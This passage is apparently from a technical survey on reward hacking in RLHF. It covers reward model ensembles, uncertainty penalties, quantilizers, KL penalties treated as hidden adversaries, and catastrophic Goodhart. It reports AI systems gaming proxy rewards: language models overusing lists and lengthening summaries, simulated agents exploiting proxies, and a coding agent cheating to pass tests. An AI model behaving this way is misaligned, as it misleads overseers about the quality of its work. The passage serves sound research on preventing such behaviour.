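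Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They then combined the scores R₁ to R₅ for prompt q and answer a in several ways, including the worst case and the average minus a penalty for disagreement:

$$\min_i R_i(q,a) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \bar R(q,a) - \lambda\,\frac{1}{5}\sum_i \big(R_i(q,a) - \bar R(q,a)\big)^2$$

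The minimum applies to each response separately, so a different model can be the adversary for every answer. This is the rectangular assumption again.

Coste and colleagues used a much larger reward model in place of human judges, which let them measure the "true" reward. With best-of-n and up to 12,500 responses, the ensembles beat single reward models by about 30%, or about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. (The abstract says "up to 70%".) Simple averaging achieved similar gains, but with wrong labels its results started to fall as n grew, unlike those of the two cautious rules. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original model to prevent this decline. Without an ensemble, the penalty had to be 20 times larger, which hurt performance.

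### When all five are wrong

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using comparisons made by people. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models, five from each of five pretraining runs. The models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data but disagreed about the responses of a language model trained against one of them. Models that shared a pretraining run disagreed less, so they made a weaker ensemble. In best-of-n summarisation with the largest of these reward models, responses chosen by a single reward model beat the original language model's 85.3% of the time. Responses chosen by an ensemble won 87.3% of the time when its members shared a pretraining run and 90% when they came from separate runs.

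These figures are for averaging. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried the minimum and found it worse overall, though more cautious rules did slightly better with smaller models on summarisation. Comparisons only reveal differences between answers to the same prompt, so each reward model can add its own constant to all its scores for that prompt. The minimum may then pick the model with the lowest constant. Before they could use the minimum, they had to fix this by adding a training term that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

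Even the best ensembles didn't stop several kinds of reward hacking. About 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data contained lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the language model's answers did. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and got shorter and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy. All the reward models in the ensemble gave high scores to outputs with these changes, so the lowest score was high too.

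In maxmin terms, the true reward was outside the set that the designer hoped would contain it. The five reward models had learned from the same data and made the same mistakes on answers far from that data. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles tend to disagree near the line between good and bad answers and to underestimate uncertainty on unfamiliar answers, which are the kind that training pushes the language model to produce.

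### Pessimistic reward models in 2025 and 2026

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the average, the minimum and the variance penalty are all related to one formula. An adversary replaces the believed distribution p of a response's reward with another distribution Q, and pays β for each unit of distance between them (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The resulting score is

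$$\min_Q \Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)\Big\} = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

If β is very large, the adversary leaves everything unchanged, and the score is the average. As β approaches zero, the score approaches the minimum. If p is a bell curve, the score is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

Suppose that eight of ten reward models give a response 1 and two give it −1. The average is 0.6 and the minimum is −1:

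| β | Exact score | Mean minus variance/2β |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.60 |

In the last row, the variance penalty gives a score far below that of any of the ten reward models, so an adversary restricted to those models could not produce it. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the penalty as the default for small ensembles, because a handful of models is too few to estimate more detailed statistics. With five models, even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%.

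They also derive a version with the signs reversed, in which uncertainty raises a response's score. With β = 1, the response above would get 0.81 instead of 0.18. This version follows from a standard Bayesian derivation of the RLHF objective. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't require an agent to be cautious, and the designer has to add caution to guard against reward hacking. The work is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show which rule does best in practice.

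Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, estimate uncertainty without an ensemble. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical responses, and they subtract the network's prediction error from the reward model's score. The error is large for unusual responses, so the method responds to distance from familiar data, as Eisenstein and colleagues had called for.

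Yu and colleagues tested it with best-of-n on a language model with 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512:

| Test | Reward model | Reward model minus error | Error alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
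| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

Caution helped on every test, but on the two unfamiliar ones, the best method was to ignore the reward model and return the most typical response. Much of the benefit on those two tests seems to come from avoiding a bad reward model rather than correcting it. An agent that prefers typical responses also cannot pick out an unusual response that is better than the rest, the same weakness as a robot that walks around new paving.

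Other papers add similar penalties to training. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) connects its penalty to pessimistic planning, in which responses lose reward for features that are uncommon in the original model's responses. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) discounts rewards for uncertainty in both the reward model and the human preferences. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) calibrates the reward model's uncertainty, gives unreliable scores less influence during training, and reports less reward hacking on three preference datasets. Hahami and colleagues also mention 2025 work that fine-tunes the reward model to be pessimistic or builds pessimism into learning from preferences. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the general form as the predicted reward minus λ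 times an uncertainty score. Each of these methods can work only as well as its uncertainty score, which has to be high on exactly the responses that the reward model overrates.

### A minimum over people

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) has a similar name and formula but addresses a different problem. It takes the minimum over groups of people with different preferences, and trains the language model to maximise the reward of the worst-off group. The closest precedent is the 2003 welding contest, where the judges had different priorities.

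Suppose 90% of users want short answers and 10% want long ones. If these percentages described a designer's uncertainty about one user, she could ask the user and remove one of the two rewards from the set. She could also use BROIL and give the 10% possibility only limited weight. With two groups of users, both rewards are true, and asking more questions doesn't remove either. Giving the smaller group little weight because it is small would defeat the purpose of taking the minimum.

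A minimum over groups also doesn't protect against reward hacking. If the reward models for both groups favour answers with lists, the language model can raise the score of the worst-off group by writing lists that neither group wants.

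## 2015–2022: Penalties that are equivalent to an adversary

Developers often keep an agent close to behaviour they already trust, such as what people usually do, without having an adversary in mind. Some of these restraints are equivalent to solving a maxmin problem over rewards. The choice of restraint then determines which rewards the agent is protected against, even if the designer never considered them.

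### Sampling from the top tenth

In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed one such restraint, the quantilizer. It requires a trusted distribution over actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by their likelihood. A q-quantilizer ranks these actions by proxy reward and samples one from the top fraction q, in proportion to their trusted probabilities. At q = 1, it samples from the whole trusted distribution. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser restricted to actions that the distribution includes.

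Dropping the lower 90% of the distribution and rescaling the rest makes each remaining action at most ten times as likely as before. In general, if D(a) is the trusted probability of action a, the quantilizer's probability Q(a) is at most D(a)/q. Let c(a) ≥ 0 be some harm that the proxy reward leaves out, and suppose it averages at most C under the trusted distribution. Then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \ \le\ \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a) \ \le\ \frac{C}{q}$$

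With q = 0.1 and C = 0.01, the average harm is at most 0.1. Suppose a trusted gardener tramples the flowers on one trip in 100, doing 1 unit of harm each time. If trampling always saves time, all of these trips rank in the top tenth, so the quantilizer tramples the flowers on one trip in ten. A maximiser would trample them on every trip if the quickest route crossed them. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, limits a 0.01-quantilizer's average harm to 100 times that of the trusted distribution.

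Unlike Huang and colleagues' guarantee, this bound doesn't require a list of features. The harm can depend on anything, as long as the trusted distribution rarely causes it.

The quantilizer also gets the highest proxy reward of any strategy that satisfies the bound for every possible harm. Such a strategy must keep the probability of each action a at or below D(a)/q, where D is the trusted distribution, because an adversary could otherwise break the bound by putting all the harm on an action that exceeds this cap. The quantilizer maximizes proxy reward under the cap by giving each action its maximum probability, starting with the highest-ranked, until the probabilities add up to one.

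Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes the problem as an explicit maxmin. The true reward is the proxy U plus a hidden part I, and the agent chooses a strategy S:

$$\max_{S}\ \min_{I}\ \mathbb{E}_{S}\big[U + I\big] \qquad \text{where}\quad \mathbb{E}_{D}[I] \ge -C$$

If I is always zero or negative, the solution is a quantilizer, and C determines the best q. Suppose the proxy rewards of trusted actions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A q-quantilizer then guarantees 1 − q/2 − C/q, which is highest at q = √(2C). For C = 0.01, the best q is about 0.14, which guarantees 0.86, compared with 0.49 for imitation. At C = 0.5 or above, the agent should just imitate.

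### Hidden benefits and repeated choices

The guarantee depends heavily on the hidden part never being positive. If the proxy also leaves out benefits, the average harm may be low only because large harms and benefits cancel out. The quantilizer might then keep the harms and lose the benefits. If hidden benefits can reach b per action, Carey's formula adds b(1 − q)/q to the possible loss. With q = 0.1, C = 0.01 and b = 1, the loss can reach 9.1 instead of 0.1. If hidden harms and benefits are both unlimited, only exact imitation has any guarantee.

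Repeated choices are another difficulty. An agent that separately quantilizes ten decisions at q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence of actions ten billion times as likely. If harm comes from the sequence as a whole, the bound is useless. Quantilizing whole policies avoids this but is harder to compute. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives a polynomial-time algorithm for a multi-step version, assuming the hidden cost is a penalty term in the reward function.

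Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with human demonstrations, training each quantilizer to imitate the demonstrations with the highest proxy reward. Agents that maximised the proxy gamed it in all three. A car rewarded for moving right stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish line, a hopping robot rewarded for leaning forward fell over, and a pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers got more true reward than these maximisers in every task.

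The 0.01-quantilizer was much better than plain imitation at hopping, but quantilizers were somewhat worse than imitation at the other two tasks. The guarantee applied only to pinball, which had 380 demonstrations. The top 1% is therefore about four games, which may be too few to learn from.

### The adversary inside a Kullback–Leibler penalty

RLHF usually relies on a softer restraint. The developer subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π₀, typically the language model before reward training. With r for the proxy reward and β for the strength of the penalty, the agent maximises

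$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities, whereas a quantilizer limits the largest ratio.

To find the adversary, let it subtract an amount Δ(a) from the reward of each action, and charge it a price that rises exponentially with the amount:

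$$\min_{\Delta}\ \Big\{\mathbb{E}_\pi[r-\Delta] + \beta\Big(\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,e^{\Delta(a)/\beta} - 1\Big)\Big\}$$

Setting the derivative with respect to Δ(a) to zero gives π(a) = π₀(a)e^{Δ(a)/β}, so the adversary's best choice is

$$\Delta(a) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

The terms in the price then add up to 1, so the price is zero. This leaves the average reward minus the average of Δ, and the average of Δ equals β times the KL divergence. The penalised agent therefore plays a maxmin game in which the adversary lowers the reward of actions the agent takes more often than the reference policy does, and raises the reward of those it takes less often.

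In the neighbour's garden, the proxy gives 0.71 for crossing the flowers and 0.458 for the road. Treat each route as a single action, and suppose that the reference policy crosses the flowers 1% of the time. The best penalised policy multiplies each reference probability by e^{r/β} and rescales:

| | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of crossing the flowers | 11.2% | 1.3% |
| Adversary's change to crossing | −0.241 | −0.249 |
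| Adversary's change to the road | +0.011 | +0.003 |
| Value of either route after the changes | 0.469 | 0.461 |
| Policy's average value to the owner | 0.386 | 0.450 |

The adversary changes the rewards until the routes tie, which leaves the agent with no reason to prefer one. (In the last row, crossing is worth −0.19 to the owner, as before.)

### What the theorems prove

Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, proved this kind of equivalence for a broad class of penalties on the occupancy measure. The adversary chooses a new reward to minimise the best value any policy can get under it plus a penalty for departing from the original reward. The minimum equals the best penalised score. They also proved that the penalised policy is optimal for the adversary's reward. In the garden, however, always trampling the flowers is also optimal for that reward,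 because both routes tie under it.

Husain and colleagues also trained agents on a simulated pendulum and a simulated running robot, using rewards that overvalued poor states. A moderate bonus for randomness raised the true reward, but a large one lowered it.

*Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) starts with the set of possible rewards and derives the penalty from it. If the rewards in each state can differ from the proxy by any vector of length up to α, the worst case lowers the agent's expected reward there by α times the length of its vector of action probabilities. That length is 1 for a deterministic choice and about 0.71 for a coin toss between two actions, so the penalty favours spreading probability across actions. The paper also extends the method to uncertain transitions. On a five-by-five grid, evaluating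 a policy took 0.02 seconds with penalties and 54.8 seconds when a solver searched for the worst case at every step.

*Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023), a later version of this work, names only four other papers that connect robustness and regularisation in reinforcement learning, although statisticians had established similar results for other kinds of learning. One of the four, Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, works out exactly which rewards a KL penalty protects against. In every state, the adversary may choose any changes that satisfy

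$$\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,e^{\Delta(a)/\beta} \ \le\ 1$$

Under every reward in this set, the policy's value is at least its penalised score. The set is rectangular across states because each state has a separate budget.

### A set that nobody chose

In the garden, the owner's true reward lowers the value of crossing by 0.9 and leaves the road alone. This reward is outside the set for every β, because the budget allows a reduction only if the adversary raises some other reward to compensate. The owner's average value is therefore below the supposed guarantee in both columns of the table. The version with a penalty still gives a bound, which is the guarantee minus the adversary's penalty for choosing the true reward. At β = 1 the penalty is 0.015, so the owner can count on 0.446, but at β = 0.1 it is 8.1, which makes the bound too low to be useful.

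Huang and colleagues' consistent reward set shrinks when an expert provides evidence about the true reward, whereas here the reference policy and β determine the set. The reference policy may contain some of that evidence if it comes from people who avoid harm, but developers set β. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) mention in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that developers often adjust it during training to keep the KL divergence near a target. A designer who lowers β to get higher scores also shrinks the set of rewards the agent is protected against, without learning anything about what people want.

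The adversary can also change the reward in ways that don't match the designer's worries. Brekelmans and colleagues trained an agent on a grid where it earned 5 for reaching a pill and lost 1 for stepping in water, with a reference policy that chose every direction equally often. Next to the pill, the implied adversary lowers the reward for moving to the pill and raises the reward for moving towards the water, although the designer wasn't worried that the penalty for water was too large.

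The adversary's set of possible rewards is also partly a matter of interpretation. A bonus for randomness and a KL penalty towards a uniform policy differ only by a constant, so they produce the same policy. But Brekelmans and colleagues show that the adversary implied by the bonus can only raise rewards, while the one implied by the KL penalty lowers some of them. For the KL penalty, Derman and colleagues also derive a different, smaller set, which changes with the policy. The equivalence is mathematically sound, but "robust to misspecified rewards" overstates what it gives the designer.

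### When the reward error has a heavy tail

The budget lets the adversary subtract at most β log(1/π₀(a)) from the reward for action a, even if it raises all the other rewards without limit. An action that the reference policy takes once in a trillion tries can therefore lose at most about 28β. If the proxy reward for that action is too high by a million, a KL penalty of ordinary strength offers little protection.

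Kwa and colleagues prove a theorem about this weakness. They write the proxy reward as true utility plus an error, and ask how often the reference policy produces outputs with very large errors. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. If the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the reference policy, there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

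The proof makes extreme outputs slightly more common. To add about 10 to the average reward, a policy can produce outputs worth t with probability 10/t. The divergence this requires depends on how rare they were:

| Reward t | New probability | Divergence if the old chance was 1/t² | Divergence if the old chance was e⁻ᵗ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

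With the heavy tail, the penalty for exploiting an error shrinks as the error grows, while with the light tail it stays at about 10 however extreme the output is. A chi-squared penalty would keep the values in the heavy-tailed column from shrinking to zero, because it averages the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm.

If the true utility has a light tail, a policy whose divergence from the reference policy shrinks to zero can't get more utility than the reference policy in the limit, even though its proxy reward can grow without bound. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The name slightly overstates the theorem, which describes wasted training rather than active harm.

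Quantilizers have a similar problem. Kwa and colleagues also study an agent that picks at random among outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, which amounts to quantilizing. If the proxy's error is independent of the true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the agent's average utility falls back to the reference policy's as the threshold rises, although the limit on harm still holds.

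The KL theorem shows that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the divergence would more likely both keep growing, which might still allow the true utility to rise. They also prove that weakening the penalty raises the true utility without bound if error and utility are independent, both have light tails, and utility has no upper limit. But they concede that independence probably fails in practice.

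Their measurements are fairly reassuring about the reward models they tested, the larger of which had 7 billion parameters. Rewards for 16,000 responses from a language model looked roughly bell-shaped, which suggests a light tail, although the results for random text were ambiguous for one model. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model scored too highly. Using the best of these sequences 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a divergence of 13.35. These results don't cover the much larger models that developers train now.

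A bounded reward rules out the catastrophic case, as Kwa and colleagues note, but not ordinary reward hacking. If a coding agent earns 1 for passing a test, it earns the same reward whether it passes honestly or by cheating. The best KL-penalised policy then has the same ratio of cheating to honest passes as the reference policy, however strong the penalty is.
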